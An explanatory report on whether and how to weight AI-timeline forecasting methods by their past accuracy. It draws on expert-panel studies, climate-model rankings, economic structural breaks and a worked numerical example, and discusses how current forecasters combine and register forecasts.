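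Weights based on past performance therefore do help on new questions, but less than the original comparison suggested. The typical advantage in Colson and Cooke's data fell from 3.4 times to 1.4 times. When they used only 20% to 40% of the questions to set the weights (two to four answers in a study with ten test questions), performance weighting won in 19 or 20 of the 33 studies, which could easily be chance.

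The advantage of performance weighting also depends on what the user wants. In the 49 studies, performance-weighted forecasts were less well calibrated on new questions than equally weighted ones, with average calibration scores of 0.43 and 0.54. Performance weighting still scored better overall because its forecasts were about twice as informative, which Cooke and colleagues equate with ranges about half as wide. Someone mainly worried about outcomes falling outside the range might therefore choose equal weights.

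In some panels, the weights changed a lot depending on which test questions were used. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for a 2018 study of ice sheets, which had 20 experts and 16 test questions, using each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to one across the sets. The researchers write that the tests support weighting by performance, but not any particular set of weights.

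Performance weighting did best in panels with at least one excellent expert. In Colson and Cooke's data, its typical advantage over equal weighting was a factor of 1.5 when the best expert's calibration score exceeded 0.05 and 1.1 when it did not. In a case study of 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) found that performance weights could improve on equal weights, but that nobody could guarantee this beforehand.

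### Averaging dates or averaging distributions

Averaging people's best guesses can hurt accuracy more than choosing the wrong weights. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 beef samples tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200, but the experts' medians averaged 533 because a few very high guesses pulled the average up. Pooling the experts' full distributions and then taking the median gave a result close to 200 with both equal and performance weights.

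Across 570 forecasts, the typical error of averaged medians was 1.46 times that of the equally weighted pool and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for whole distributions, and the typical error with equal weights was about 13% larger than with performance weights. The performance weights were probably tested on the same questions used to set them, which would make them look better.

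Averaging percentiles also makes a forecast look too certain. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which neither expert considers likely. Similarly, averaging AGI medians of 2027 and 2050 gives a date between 2038 and 2039 and hides the disagreement, while a linear pool keeps both possibilities.

### Are differences between experts only random?

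Weighting by skill makes no sense if the differences between experts are noise. To test whether they are, Cooke and colleagues compared the real panel in each of the 49 studies with 1,000 scrambled versions. They made each scrambled panel by randomly dealing out the real answers to artificial experts, question by question, which removed any lasting difference between people.

If the differences between experts were random, the real panel's average calibration score should fall in the top 5% of its scrambled versions in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. The worst experts in the real panels were also worse than scrambling could explain, and this departure from chance was even clearer than for the best experts. Much of the benefit of weighting may therefore come from removing bad forecasters. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the differences could be purely random in about a fifth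 of the panels.

They also claim that rejecting randomness means rejecting the view that equal weights are at least as good, but that does not follow. In the two-forecaster example, one forecaster is permanently better, yet equal weights still do better until the scorer has about 11 independent questions. Performance weighting beats equal weights only if the forecasters differ in skill and the scorer has enough data to measure the difference.

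### Updating weights as results come in

Researchers in online learning, a branch of computer science, have rules that come with a guarantee even if nothing is known about the questions. The forecaster starts with equal weights and, after each result, multiplies every method's weight by exp(−η × loss), where the loss is a score between 0 and 1, such as the Brier score, and η is a constant that sets the speed of adjustment. With N methods and T questions, a suitable η keeps the total loss within

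√((T/2) ln N)

of the loss of the best single method, whatever the outcomes are. The questions need not be independent.

With 15 questions and 4 methods, the allowance is √(7.5 × 1.39), or 3.2 in total. That is about 0.21 a question, which is too loose to be useful. If the best method's loss averages 0.05 a question, the guarantee allows an average loss of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Reducing the allowance to 0.02 a question would take about 1,700 questions.

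Bayes' rule has a tighter guarantee under the log score. If it starts from equal weights, its total loss exceeds the best method's by at most ln N for N methods. With 4 methods and 15 questions, that is 1.39 nats in total, or 0.09 per question. The average gap between the 80% and 60% methods in the last section is also 0.09 nats, so the guarantee could still allow a much better method's whole advantage to disappear.

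Both guarantees are relative to the best single method, which may be worse than a plain average, for example when two methods err equally in opposite directions. The rules also assume that each result arrives before the next forecast is due, but many AI questions are open at the same time and resolve together.

### Which of these conditions do AI forecasts meet?

Weighting needs the shortest track record to beat equal weights when forecasters differ greatly in skill, as AI methods do. For example, METR's original trend missed the time horizon of early 2026 by about twice the factor by which AI 2027's accelerating curve missed it. However, weighting helped Cooke's panels most when at least one expert was well calibrated. AI forecasting may not meet that condition, since both groups in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated AI progress.

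AI forecasting questions do not meet the independence condition, and the classical model is especially sensitive to this. Suppose ten benchmark questions depend entirely on the pace of progress, so that all ten results land at the same percentile of an expert's forecasts. An expert with perfectly calibrated 90% ranges would then miss all ten in one year out of ten, and would get a calibration score below one in a trillion for that year. Another expert whose ranges are far too wide would get nearly all the weight.

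Test questions should also resemble the target. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 questions, in the same field and format as the quantities of interest, because skill at one task may not carry over to another. They cite studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Questions about next year's benchmark scores are a poor match for questions about when AGI will arrive. Many AI questions on platforms and markets also have yes-or-no answers, and the classical model needs far more test questions of that kind. AI Digest's survey came closer to Cooke's format, since some respondents gave ranges, but it had only seven such questions.

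Weigel could run two fixed models over 40 past summers, but trend rules are the only AI forecasting methods that allow a comparable hindcast, and only over a few years. Cooke's panels manage with about ten test questions partly because experts answer them in the same exercise as the questions of interest, so the experts' skill does not need to last. Weighting AI methods by their scores for 2025 assumes that their skill will last until 2030 or later.

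## Does forecasting skill survive a change of regime?

A method that was more accurate in the past may lose its lead after a regime change, a change in the process that generates outcomes. Climate scientists and economists have tested whether past skill carries over, with mixed results.

### Rankings of climate models over the twentieth century

Reifen and Toumi (2009), in *Climate projections*, tested whether the climate models closest to observations in one period were also closest in the next. They ranked 17 models by their error in average temperature over one period, such as 1900–1919, then averaged the results of the best few and measured that average's error over the next period, 1920–1939. They repeated this for every group size from the single best model to the best 16, moving both periods forward a year at a time up to 1999.

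For global temperature, the selected groups had larger errors than random groups of the same size and did not improve on the plain average of all 17 models. In Siberia, groups of two to five selected models did slightly better than the full set on average, but they beat it in only 62% of the test periods. In the last two decades of the century, when greenhouse warming was stronger, the best selected group had an error of 0.05 °C, compared with 0.06 °C for the full set, and it was more accurate in 60% of the periods.

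On average, 62% of the eight best models in one 20-year period dropped out of the best eight in the next. If the second ranking had been random, the expected figure would have been 53%, because 9 of the 17 models fall outside the top eight. With 30-year averages the figure was 59%, and with 10-year averages it was 46%, slightly better than chance.

The test is limited because a century contains only four pairs of consecutive, non-overlapping 20-year periods, and moving the periods forward a year at a time adds little independent evidence. Natural variability also affects 20-year averages, so chance can change the models' ranking from one period to the next even if some models are better. Weigel reads the study more favorably, as showing that skill persists slightly.

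Reifen and Toumi suspect that different processes matter at different times. A model that simulates sea ice well may do best while melting ice drives temperatures, and one that simulates the tropics well may do best when El Niño dominates. Weigel doubts weights on projections for 2100 for a similar reason. Modellers use simplified formulas for processes too small to simulate, and formulas that work in the present climate may fail in a warmer one. Carbon-cycle feedbacks, in which warming changes how much carbon dioxide land and oceans absorb, are small now but could become large. Two models that differ only in such a feedback would match the twentieth century almost equally well and then diverge. Weigel concludes that equal weights may be safer for many long-range projections, unless what scientists observe is clearly related to what they project.

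### Why projections of global warming held up

Past projections of global temperature have done well. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections published since 1970 with the temperatures measured after publication. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Of the other seven, four projected too much warming and three too little.

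Some projections missed because they assumed the wrong future emissions. To separate that error from errors in the physics, Hausfather and colleagues divided each model's warming by its change in forcing, the extra heating from greenhouse gases and other human influences. They then multiplied the result by 3.7 watts per square metre, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The middle scenario that James Hansen's team published in 1988 overestimated warming by about 54%, but its forcing also grew 27% faster than actual forcing. Since 1.54/1.27 is about 1.21, the overestimate after adjusting for forcing is only about 21%, which is within the uncertainty.

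The earliest climate models also made their projections just before a regime change. In the early 1970s, scientists thought the world had been cooling for a few decades, so extrapolating the trend would have projected more cooling. The models projected warming because they included the effect of carbon dioxide, which was about to dominate. They got the next decades right without needing a good fit to the recent trend.

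The response to forcing is also simple, since warming is roughly proportional to forcing as long as forcing changes slowly and the deep ocean stays at about the same temperature. Both conditions held over most of the projection periods. The correction worked badly for Hansen's lowest scenario, in which forcing stayed roughly constant after 2000, because the oceans warm slowly and temperature does not level off as soon as forcing suddenly stops growing. That scenario scored 0.66 for temperature alone and 0.28 after the correction, where 1 is a perfect projection and 0 is no better than assuming no change.

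These results are compatible with Reifen and Toumi's, because Reifen and Toumi compared the models with each other, while Hausfather and colleagues compared each model with a forecast of no change. If all the models contain roughly the right greenhouse physics, they can all beat that forecast without any of them staying ahead of the others. The average score was 0.69, but the models' ranking depended on the measure. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection had the second-best score for temperature, 0.91, and the second-worst for the response to forcing, 0.41. Gavin (2019), in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*, explains that Mitchell's model was too sensitive but assumed too little forcing, and the two errors cancelled. Weighting by temperature would have favoured a model that was right partly by luck, and whose errors would have stopped cancelling once forcing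 reached its true level.

Compute anchors resemble climate projections in that they combine forecasts of an input (effective compute) with an assumed response (the capability that results from that compute). People checking Cotra's model have corrected the input, as climate scientists correct the forcing. But nobody has a theory of how capability responds to compute that is comparable to greenhouse physics, so the success of the climate projections gives little support to the anchors.

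### Structural breaks in economic forecasting

People change their behaviour when conditions change, which makes economic relations less stable than physical ones. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relation fitted to past data can disappear when a government tries to use it. One of his examples was the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be lower and output higher when inflation is higher. In his model, producers see the price of their own goods before they know the general price level. When all prices rise unexpectedly, they mistake part of the rise for higher demand for their goods and produce more. Output therefore exceeds its trend only when inflation is higher than people expected.

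Suppose output exceeds its trend by half the difference between actual and expected inflation, and people expect 2%. Output is then 1% above trend in years with 4% inflation and 1% below in years with no inflation, so a statistician will find a stable relation between inflation and output. According to that relation, raising inflation permanently to 6% would keep output 2% above trend. But once people expect 6%, output returns to trend. The relation fitted every past year, so checking it against the old data would not have revealed the problem.

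Lucas thought this was only occasionally important for short-term forecasts but fundamental for judging new policies. The same distinction applies to AI. Forecasters measured the growth of time horizons while companies were competing to go faster, and the measured rate may be a poor guide to growth if governments limit training runs. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 likewise excludes a deliberate slowdown.

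Some economists responded with models in which people look ahead, hoping they would survive policy changes. Estrella and Fuhrer found that some of these models may be less stable than backward-looking models that fit the data better. A model with a plausible mechanism may therefore still fail in a new regime.

Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, argues that most severe forecasting failures are caused by a shift in a series' long-run average. Suppose growth varies randomly from year to year around an average of 2, with a variance of 1. A forecaster who always predicts 2 has an expected squared error of 1. One who repeats last year's figure has an expected squared error of 2, because that figure has its own random variation. If the average moves to 5, the first forecaster's expected error rises to 1 + 3², or 10, and stays there. The second forecaster's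 rises to 11 for one year and then returns to 2. A track record from before the shift favours the first forecaster, who does far worse afterwards, and a longer record from that period would favour the first forecaster more strongly.

Hendry notes that simple rules of the second kind regularly win forecasting competitions, even though they include no causal variables. He also finds that some breaks are hard to detect. In a simulation with two variables and 120 periods, he reversed the sign of three of the four coefficients linking each period to the last. Standard tests detected the change less than 25% of the time because the averages stayed the same. Forecasts stay fairly accurate after such a break, but advice about a policy's effects can be wrong.

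Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, tested whether asset prices predicted inflation and growth in seven countries from 1959 to 1999. Some did in some countries and periods, but an indicator's past success was largely unrelated to its later performance. The working-paper version adds that combining these unstable forecasts seemed to improve reliably on forecasts based only on a series' own past values. This evidence supports combining methods even when nobody can predict which will work next.

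According to Rossi's *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (2021), a break in a model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. She recommends measuring forecasting ability directly, over parts of the record instead of the whole. AI forecasters have too little data to follow this advice. If a year of questions carries as much information as 1.9 independent ones, as in the earlier example, a two-year window provides the equivalent of fewer than four.

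### Two methods that agree until the change

Suppose two methods both gave 60% to every event before a regime change, and that they now give 80% and 10% to an event after it. Because their past forecasts were identical, Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged even after a thousand resolved questions. Weighting by any scoring rule also fails to separate them, because their scores are the same. With equal starting weights the pooled probability is 45%, and with other weights it could be anything from 10% to 80%.

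Small differences between forecasts made before the change do little to show which method is better. If one method gave 62%, the other gave 60%, and the true probability was 62%, each question would provide about 0.0008 nats of expected evidence, and reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 3,600 independent questions. A single question after the change provides much more evidence if one method gives 80% and the other 10%. If the event happens, the odds shift by a factor of 8 towards the method that gave 80%. If it does not, they shift by a factor of 4.5 towards the other.

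A year of measurements cannot separate two forecasts of AI time horizons that imply very different futures. One is a curve that doubles every 4.5 months, and the other is AI 2027's accelerating curve, whose first doubling also takes 4.5 months but whose later doublings are faster. After 12.2 months, the accelerating curve has grown by a factor of 8 and the steady curve by a factor of 6.5, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimates. The accelerating curve completes ten doublings in 29 months. The steady curve takes 45 months, and by then the accelerating curve has reached an infinite horizon.

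Forecasters can still examine the reasons for each curve, study other technologies that went through a similar change, or look for early signs on which the methods disagree. The last approach has done badly so far on AI risk. The worried and sceptical groups in Karger's project found no early question that would bring their views much closer, and short-range accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with long-range risk estimates.

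### Has the regime already changed for AI?

AI forecasters have to consider at least three possible regime changes. The first is the faster trend since 2024. METR's estimated doubling time is shorter when the fitted data start later. This could reflect a sudden break or a gradual acceleration, and METR's change of tasks may account for some of it. Picking the break date after seeing the data also adds a parameter to the fit, which makes the new trend look more certain than it is.

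The second possible change is slower growth in computing power, which the AI Futures Project expects. If physical compute grew by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of the 3.6 that Epoch AI measured, and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, effective compute would grow by a factor of 4.5 a year instead of 10.7. A 100,000-fold increase in effective compute would then take 7.7 years instead of 4.9.

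A curve drawn against time would miss this slowdown, while a curve drawn against compute would include it once the forecaster updated the compute input. Both curves fit the past equally well while compute grows at a steady rate, so a forecaster cannot tell from their records which is better. The compute curve could also be wrong after the change if it doesn't account for slower progress in algorithms, which might occur because researchers need compute for their experiments.

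The third possible change is that AI has begun to do a substantial part of AI research. Earlier trends came from human researchers whose numbers and budgets grew, but AI systems doing research could improve themselves through their own work. If that feedback becomes strong, the past rate of progress won't predict the future rate.

The strongest evidence that this feedback has started comes from METR, which found in its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic that the pace of progress had roughly doubled and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. The rising success of OpenAI's agents on longer research tasks also suggests that it has started. Neither finding shows that the feedback is strong, because AI could raise the pace of research once and not keep raising it. In that case, a forecaster would only need a steeper trend line.

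The opposing evidence is also from 2026. The low end of METR's range for the speed-up was almost no speed-up, and its experiment with programmers found only a small gain. METR's staff also found no use for the evaluations that models designed, and designing evaluations is a more open-ended part of research. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI also showed slower growth than the forecasts implied.

The evidence makes some acceleration from AI more likely than not. The evidence on whether AI can do the parts of research that are hard to check is much weaker, and a lasting feedback loop probably requires AI to do them.

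Which scores count also depends on when the regime changed. If AI research entered a new regime in October 2025, the four benchmark questions from 2022 and nearly all of AI Digest's survey belong to the old one. That would leave about a year of results from the new regime, including the AI Futures Model's failed forecast of the speed-up at Anthropic. A scorer who thinks nothing fundamental has changed would keep all the scores and might weight the methods differently.

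### What easier questions say about harder ones

Otto, Ferro and colleagues (2015), in *On judging the credibility of climate predictions*, offer a way to judge a forecast using past performance on different problems. They define a forecast's credibility as how well someone expects it to perform. They doubt that anyone can deduce credibility from a climate model's design, because its faults are hard to trace through such a complex system. They also doubt that scientists can extrapolate it from past scores, because conditions will differ and modellers may have tuned the models to the past. But scientists can often judge that one forecasting problem is harder than another.

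Let F(s) be the share of forecasts on a set of past problems that had an error of s or less. The chance that the error on a new problem is s or less is at most F(s) if the problem is harder than those in the set, and at least F(s) if it is easier. Past performance therefore bounds this chance even when it does not provide an estimate of it.

Otto and colleagues used runs of HadCM3, a British climate model that was started every year from 1960 to 2000 with ten slightly different sets of initial conditions. They treated one run as the truth and used another to forecast it. A year ahead, about 90% of the errors in global temperature were below 0.1 °C. They expected forecasts ten years ahead to be harder, with at most 90% of errors below 0.1 °C. They also expected larger errors when a French model supplied the truth. Both expectations were correct.

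Finally, they expected the model to do worst at forecasting real observations. Its errors there were slightly larger than when it forecast its own runs but smaller than when it forecast the French model. This mistake would at least have made users too cautious instead of overconfident. Otto and colleagues recommend practising on problems with known answers, so that people learn when they tend to misjudge difficulty.

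The date of AGI seems clearly harder to forecast than next year's benchmark scores. In AI Digest's survey, 77% of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the outcome, so their 80% intervals for AGI should contain the truth no more than about 77% of the time. The superforecasters of 2022 gave an average probability of 9.7% to four AI results that all happened. If AGI is harder to forecast, their low probabilities for it deserve no more trust than their forecasts of those four results.

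Judgements about which forecasts are harder can be wrong for AI, as they were for HadCM3. In the survey, the median forecast captured 98% of the rise in scores on very hard mathematics problems but only 44% of the rise in company revenue, although a reasonable person before 2025 might have thought revenue was easier to forecast. A distant date could also be easier to forecast in one respect, because jumps from single model releases matter less over ten years than over one. Each limit also comes from only a few outcomes, which probably depended on each other.

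Weighting methods requires ranking them, and upper limits on their performance are not enough to rank them. Suppose method A comes within a factor of two of the answer on 80% of easy questions, and method B on 40%. On a harder question, A's chance is at most 80% and B's at most 40%, so A's could be 30% and B's 35%. A scorer could rank A first only by showing that A's chance is above 40%, which would take results from a set of questions even harder than the target. Otto and colleagues expect such sets to be difficult to find for climate, and AI forecasters have no resolved questions harder than the date of AGI. Upper limits are therefore more useful for widening a forecast's range than for setting weights.

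### Discounting weights when transfer is doubtful

A scorer who doubts that past rankings will last can still use them in part. Suppose the record gives two methods weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the scorer thinks there is a 25% chance that the ranking will hold for the target question. Otherwise the record is uninformative and the weights should be equal. The first method's weight is then 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.575, and the second's is 0.425. For n methods the rule is

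new w_k = t w_k + (1 − t)/n

where t is the chance that the ranking persists. Under a linear pool, these weights give exactly the same probability as working out the forecast in both cases and averaging the results by their chances. If compute anchors had the weight of 0.8 and the semi-informative priors had 0.2, the pooled probability of transformative AI by 2050 would be 40%. With the discount it is 32%, compared with 29% under equal weights.

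The record's weights of 0.8 and 0.2 should already allow for the small number of resolved questions, which leaves doubt about whether a method was really better in the past. Applying the transfer discount as well does not count that doubt twice, because the discount is for the separate possibility that a method that was better in the past will not be better later.

A ranking of methods by past accuracy should be less likely to hold the further away the forecast target is. This would be true, for example, if the ranking held until some change made the record useless, and that change had a 20% chance of happening each year.

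| Years until the question resolves | Chance that the ranking still holds | Weight of the first method | Weight of the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 64% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The 20% is an assumption, and nobody has the data to estimate it for AI. The studies of climate models and asset prices suggest low values of t for long ranges. The Good Judgment Project found that skill persisted more, but over successive seasons of similar questions. A method should get a higher value if it includes the cause of the expected change, as the early climate models did. For example, a compute-based forecast may keep its advantage if chip supply slows, but lose it if AI starts to speed up AI research and the model has no term for that.

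The formula also leaves out the chance that the ranking reverses, as it did in the shifting-average example. If there is a 25% chance that the ranking holds, a 15% chance that it reverses and a 60% chance that the record is uninformative, the first method's weight is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.60 × 0.5, or 0.53. If the ranking is as likely to reverse as to hold, both methods get a weight of 0.5, regardless of the length of the record or the gap in their scores.

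## How could AI forecasts be weighted with the record that exists now?

AI forecasting methods have few resolved questions in their track records, one surprise can affect many questions at once, and a method that did well in 2025 may not do well in 2030. Each problem is a reason to keep weights close to equal. A scorer can roughly estimate the size of each, and an invented example shows how much a track record still counts after adjusting for all three.

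### An invented example

Suppose methods A, B, C and D assign an event probabilities of 70%, 15%, 25% and 40%. All four also forecast the same 12 questions, which have since resolved. A has the best total log score on those questions, B is 3 nats behind it, C is 1.5 behind and D is 0.5 behind.

| Step | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Weight of D | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
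| Equal weights | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 37.5% |
| Full Bayesian weights | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 53.5% |
| Counting 12 questions as 2.4 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 41.6% |
| Adding a 50% transfer discount | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 39.6% |

Under Bayes' rule, a method with a deficit of d nats gets a factor of exp(−d), which is 1 for A, 0.05 for B, 0.22 for C and 0.61 for D. Dividing each factor by the sum of all four, 1.88, gives the weights in the second row. A gets more than half of the total weight.

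The third row allows for questions with correlated outcomes. If every pair of questions has a correlation of 0.36, the 12 questions count as about 2.4 independent ones, a fifth as many. The scorer therefore counts only a fifth of each method's deficit, which is the same as raising each method's likelihood (the probability it gave to everything that happened) to the power 0.2. B's deficit falls from 3 nats to 0.6, and its weight rises from 0.03 to 0.17.

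The last row assumes a 50% chance that the past ranking still holds for the new event, so its weights are halfway between those in the third row and equal weights.

After both corrections, the record has moved the forecast by 2.1 percentage points. A longer record would move it further. If each of the next four years brought 12 more questions with equally lopsided results, and each year's surprises were independent, the discounted deficits would grow to 3, 1.5 and 0.5 nats, and the pooled forecast would be 53.5% before the transfer discount and 45.5% after it. A correlation of 0.1 instead of 0.36 would also move the forecast further, but only a little, to a final figure of 42.1%.

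A single question could account for A's whole lead over B if A gave the outcome 40% and B gave it 2%. If the scorer drops that question and the other gaps stay the same, the full Bayesian forecast falls from 53.5% to 40.6%. The final figure falls only from 39.6% to 37.9%, because the corrections had already removed most of that question's influence.

Some choices unrelated to the record change the forecast as much as weighting by the record does, or more. With equal weights, switching the pooling rule to the geometric mean of odds lowers the forecast to 35.5%, a drop about as large as the rise from weighting by the record. If A and D rely on the same data and the scorer counts them as one method, equal weighting gives 31.7%.

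### Five ways to set the weights

Equal weights require no estimates, and in the example they give a forecast within about two percentage points of the corrected answer. But that forecast depends on which methods are on the list. Adding a fifth method that copies A raises it from 37.5% to 44%. The scorer should therefore set a rule for what counts as a separate method before seeing the forecasts.

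Shrunken weights, like those in the last two rows of the table, stay near equal while the record is short and move towards performance weights as it grows. But both corrections depend on guessed constants, so someone who wants a high forecast can choose a power closer to 1. Changing the power alone could produce any forecast from 37.5% to 53.5% here. Choosing the constants in advance and publishing the equally weighted result alongside would make it harder to steer the forecast this way.

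A model may be adequate for one purpose and not another, which is a reason to set separate weights for each target and time range. Using the last section's illustrative chances of persistence, 80% for one year and 11% for ten, the example gives 40.8% for an event a year away and 38.0% for one ten years away. Splitting the record loses less information than it seems to. If the scorer divides the 12 questions into two groups of six and the correlations stay the same, each group is worth 2.1 independent questions, compared with 2.4 for all 12. The loss is greater if questions within a group are more alike than questions in different groups. The larger problem is that there are no resolved questions about the date of AGI, the target people care about most, so its weights have to be equal or borrowed from other targets.

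A scorer could also keep equal weights but exclude any method that fails a basic test. Much of the benefit of performance weighting in Cooke's expert panels may have come from removing bad forecasters, and a gross failure takes less data to detect than a small difference in skill. But exclusion is an extreme form of weighting because it sets a method's weight to zero. Removing B from the example raises the forecast from 37.5% to 45%, over three times the change from weighting by the corrected record. Yet B's discounted deficit of 0.6 nats amounts to odds of less than 2 to 1 against B.

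The test should therefore check for faults that can be found without closely comparing scores, such as probabilities that contradict each other, or an estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI that developers have already exceeded without producing it. If the fault is a bug that can be fixed, as in the model behind AI 2027, fixing the method makes more sense than dropping it.

The last option is to report the range of forecasts over all reasonable weights. If "reasonable" means that no method gets a weight below 0.1 or above 0.5, the combined forecast in the example ranges from 26% to 51%. An official who would act on any probability above 20% then does not need to settle the weights, but one who would act only above 40% does. The limits on the weights are also a choice, and without them the range is 15% to 70%, the lowest and highest forecasts from the individual methods.

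*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, proposes a related way to report uncertainty. Analysts would separately rate the strength of the evidence that a risk will occur and the evidence that it will not, and the two ratings need not add up to 1. If the evidence for the event is rated 0.3 and the evidence against it 0.2, the event's "belief" is 0.3 and its "plausibility" is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. The gap of 0.5 between them shows how much is unknown, which a pooled 39.6% does not.

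### How forecasters combine methods now

The best-known combinations of AI timeline methods use weights set by judgement, as Epoch AI's staff and the AI Futures Project have done. For their August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project's forecasters used three methods to estimate when the automated coder will arrive: time horizons, company revenue and coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland and colleagues explain that the uplift an automated coder implies is much clearer than the time horizon it needs. Each forecaster assigned personal weights to the three methods, and the model combined them.

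All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project considers a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. When methods agree, their weights hardly affect the pooled date, so the team had little reason to debate the weights. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if three separate teams had produced the dates, because all three methods feed the same model and the same people chose the inputs.

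The team also uses its track record to rescale its scenario. The AI Futures Project describes four steps: write a detailed path for the future, wait, check whether events are roughly following it and at what pace, then speed up or slow down the rest of the path to match. The path in the AI 2027 timelines model reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the wait is 23/0.65, or about 35 months, which gives March 2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues likewise put the automated coder in 2028 if the 65% pace continues. At the 70% to 90% pace that the team estimated in August, the same calculation gives a date between about June 2027 and January 2028.

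If every method predicts progress that is too fast, every weighted average of them will too. Rescaling by the measured pace can correct this by making the forecast later than all of them. But rescaling assumes that one number describes both past and future progress. AI 2027's later stages depend on AI speeding up its own development, and the pace of 2025 is weak evidence of how strong that effect will be. The 65% is also an estimate from a single year of related results, so it is open to the same doubts as a set of weights. Moving it halfway to 100% would change the March 2028 date to about August 2027.

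There is also no stated rule for when events have stopped following the path. A scenario whose writers can always adjust its speed is hard to prove wrong, unless they say beforehand what would make them abandon it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, says the field lacks resolved forecasts for calibration and independent checks of its influential models. It recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimizing around a point estimate, as defence planners prepare for unlikely attacks without first agreeing on their probability. It also recommends setting triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or doing more than half of AI research.

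This approach avoids much of the weighting problem, although planners with limited money still have to decide how much to spend on each scenario. The review is less convincing when it argues that the movement towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because several independent methods show it, since the methods are not really independent.

### Getting more out of the next few years

Users of a forecasting method can learn more by scoring its inputs separately every year, as Astral Codex Ten did for Cotra's compute anchors. If most of the error comes from one input, as it did there, they can replace that input instead of giving the whole method less weight.

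Accurate forecasts of compute don't test predictions of what AI will be able to do with a given amount of it, which account for most of the uncertainty in the AI Futures Project's timelines. Some inputs, such as how much AI speeds up AI research, are also hard to measure. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI speeds up AI software research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. When the team graded the scenario, it had a randomized trial by METR, in which open-source programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools, and a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff reported a median speed-up of 2 in coding. The two studies covered different people and tools, and neither measured research as a whole.

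Forecasters can also register forecasts in advance. A useful registration would include the date, the version of the method, a full probability distribution and the rule for deciding the outcome. That would settle disputes like the one over when Kokotajlo's median changed. AI Digest's surveys come close to this standard, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* invited readers to take the 2026 round. AI 2027 also contains forecasts for 2026, including annualized revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion for the leading company.

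The scenario has no registered forecasts for most of the benchmarks its writers now consider important, because those benchmarks did not exist in April 2025. A forecaster could avoid this problem by registering a rule, such as "the error rate on any new benchmark will halve every six months", and letting someone else choose the benchmarks later. The RAND review recommends that organisations compare influential models with outcomes as evidence accumulates, and that these organisations be independent of the companies whose future they forecast.

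The choice of questions matters at least as much as their number. If two methods give 80% and 20%, and 80% is right, one question provides an average of 0.83 nats of evidence for the better method. That is about as much as 40 questions on which they give 60% and 50%. A scorer who wants to tell methods apart should therefore look for questions on which they disagree widely.

When forecasters disagree about an unlikely event, the outcome they all expect gives little evidence about who is more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists a question from the 2022 tournament on whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Domain experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the evidence favors the experts by 9 to 1. If he does not, it favors the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

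A question must also bear on the forecast that matters. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose a measure of this. Suppose that X is the distant event and A is a nearer one that might foreshadow it. A panel estimates the probability of X if A happens and if it does not, and the organisers calculate

Evidence Ratio = |mean p(X given A) − mean p(X given not A)| / (ε + average standard deviation)

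The standard deviations measure how much panellists disagree in each case, and ε is presumably a small constant that keeps the ratio finite. In an illustration, A is an AI system scoring above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030, and X is a year of world economic growth above 15% by 2045. X has a probability of 45% if A happens and 10% if it does not. If panellists' estimates typically vary by 10 points, the ratio is about 3.5. When A is instead the Boston Red Sox winning the 2030 World Series, X has a probability of 15% either way and the ratio is zero.

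A high ratio shows that the panel agrees on what A would mean, but the panel could be wrong. The ratio also doesn't account for how likely A is, so the researchers advise question writers to avoid events that would be very informative but almost certainly won't happen.

### A search for questions that would change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such questions in Karger's project, which ran in April and May 2023 with 11 concerned and 11 sceptical participants. It calls the project an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together on what would settle the disagreement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism community.

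For eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and proposed questions that would resolve by 2030. They were looking for cruxes, the questions whose answers would most change each side's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute counted extinction and an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as existential catastrophes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

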